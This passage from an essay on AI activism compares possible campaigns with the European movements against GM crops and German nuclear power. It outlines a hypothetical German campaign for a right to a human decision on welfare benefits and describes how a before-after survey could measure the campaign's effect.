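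Both sides worry about polarisation. De Simone wants to avoid, at all costs, AI becoming a party issue as climate change did in America. It has already moved some way in that direction. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans consider the risks of AI very serious. In Labow's figures, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans think AI is developing too fast. But about eight in ten Americans, with similar shares in both parties, want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. A campaign for human control would therefore start with broader support than one for slowing AI down.

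### Genetically modified crops and nuclear power

Charlie Harrison, a researcher who has taken part in AI protests, argued in 2023 that other movements offer better lessons. In Harrison's view, the best comparisons are technologies driven, like AI, by large companies and rival governments. Electricity is a poor comparison because individual inventors developed it, although sceptics often cite it to argue that nobody can hold back such a useful technology. Better comparisons include fossil fuels and nuclear power, but Harrison studied genetically modified (GM) crops most closely.

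GM crops had powerful backers and had caused no disaster, yet European opinion turned against them within a few years. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep had made people uneasy about food and genetics, although neither involved GM crops. Activists destroyed field trials and pressed supermarkets to remove GM ingredients. Several countries passed their own bans, and by 1999 the EU had in effect stopped approving new GM crops. Harrison found no protest against GM crops from the late 1990s that drew tens of thousands of people, so a movement may not need marches that large.

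In 2010, the German government extended the lives of nuclear plants, a decision worth around €73 billion in extra profits to energy companies. It reversed the decision after the 2011 Fukushima accident and huge protests, and the last plants closed in April 2023 despite an energy crisis.

Harrison estimates that protest raised the probability of the European halt on GM approvals by 30 to 50 percentage points and of Germany's nuclear exit by 10 to 30. Harrison based these judgements on reading the history, spending 70 to 80 hours on GM crops but only two to five on nuclear power, rather than on a statistical model. Harrison first calculated the effect as if the outcome had been certain once people protested, then revised the definition after a reader pointed out that this would exaggerate the effect. The estimate of 40 to 70 points for British climate policy in 2019 looks high for the net-zero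 target, since ministers asked for advice on a new date before Extinction Rebellion's launch.

Harrison looked for cases in which people had rejected a technology, so the list can't show how often such campaigns fail. GM crops did not meet the same resistance in the United States, where farmers now plant more than 70 million hectares of them.

GM food is also an imperfect comparison for AI. European shoppers gave up very little by refusing GM food, while many people find AI useful. Supermarkets could remove a few ingredients, but banks, hospitals and tax offices can use AI models without the public seeing them. Individual European countries could ban GM crops without falling behind in a military or economic race, which may not be true of restricting AI.

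GM crops and nuclear power are probably better guides for a campaign against a specific model or data centre. Climate change is a closer comparison for gradual disempowerment, because fossil fuels are also used throughout the economy and each user gains by continuing to burn them. But campaigners against GM crops won before European farmers depended on the crops, which again favours acting early on gradual disempowerment.

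Harrison also advises AI protesters, who currently talk mostly about risk, to talk about injustice and name who is responsible, as GM campaigners did with the seed company Monsanto. Gradual disempowerment makes this advice hard to follow because, in Kulveit and colleagues' account, it can happen without anyone acting maliciously. To follow it, a campaign would have to find someone whom a particular institution had wronged.

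### An example: the right to a human decision

One hypothetical example is a German campaign about welfare benefits. Germany's social code already allows a computer to issue a benefits decision on its own unless the case calls for an official.

The demand would be that no authority may refuse, cut or stop a benefit unless a named official has examined the case and had the power to decide otherwise. This is short enough to put on a banner. Campaigners would address it to the federal parliament, which can amend the social code. The law would need to guarantee time for each case as well as require a signature. An official who had to approve 400 decisions in an eight-hour day would have 72 seconds for each and would probably approve whatever the software produced.

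The most likely allies are the public-service union Verdi, whose members do this work, and welfare associations such as VdK, which help people appeal against benefit decisions. Other workers might join if they feared the same treatment. Saad reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026) that 27% of U.S. workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. AI safety groups could support the demand without asking anyone to accept their forecasts about superintelligence.

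Some benefit claimants might oppose the demand to keep people involved in decisions, because software could decide in a minute what now takes months and might make fewer mistakes. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* uses welfare benefits as an example of how keeping people involved will mean a worse service if AI becomes better at distributing them. Campaigners could answer that quick approvals may stay automatic, since their demand covers only decisions that hurt someone. They could also cite the finding that automating public services strains most EU budgets. That finding may not persuade the benefits agency, which would keep the savings on wages while the treasury lost the tax revenue.

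The legal route is much clearer here than for gradual disempowerment in general. The claimant is somebody whose benefit a computer stopped, and the harm is the missing money. The duty could come from EU data-protection law, which gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal effects, though national law can make exceptions if it includes safeguards. There is a partial precedent from 2020, when a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that combined personal data to flag possible welfare fraud, because it violated the right to private life. The claimants included civil rights groups and a trade union federation. But the judges objected mainly to the system's secrecy and did not say that a person must make the decision. A similar German ruling might lead the government to publish how its software works and keep using it.

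If the campaign succeeded, it would preserve some jobs and keep some officials who can make an exception or refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues consider such officials an important link between states and citizens. But one service is a tiny part of a state, so the campaign would matter for gradual disempowerment only if similar rules spread to the courts, the police and the tax office.

A before-after survey could test the campaign's effect on the public. Organisers would fix the dates of several national days of action months ahead, so that they weren't reacting to an AI scandal. Researchers would question a fresh random sample every day for two weeks before and two weeks after each one. They would ask separately about:

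- salience, by having people name the country's most important problems
- concern about computers making decisions about people's lives
- support for the proposed law
- what the campaigners want, in the respondent's own words

They would also ask about an unrelated worry, such as immigration, that shouldn't change.

The survey would have to be large. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real change, researchers need roughly this many people in each period:

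people needed = 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the share who agree at the start and d is the change to detect. If half the public supports the law and the campaign raises that by two percentage points, researchers would need to interview 16 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.02², or 10,000 people before and 10,000 after. They could reach that total over four days of action, with 2,500 interviews before and 2,500 after each one, which would also make it less likely that one unrelated news story explained the result. An ordinary poll with 1,000 people before and 1,000 after would reliably detect only changes of about six points or more.

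Researchers should repeat the questions three months later, because attention to climate protests often faded within days. They should also decide in advance what to do if an AI system causes a scandal during the survey, for example by leaving out that day of action. If parliament did amend the social code, the survey couldn't show that the campaign was the reason. To show that, researchers would need the drafts of the bill, the dates ministers requested them and the records of whom those ministers met.
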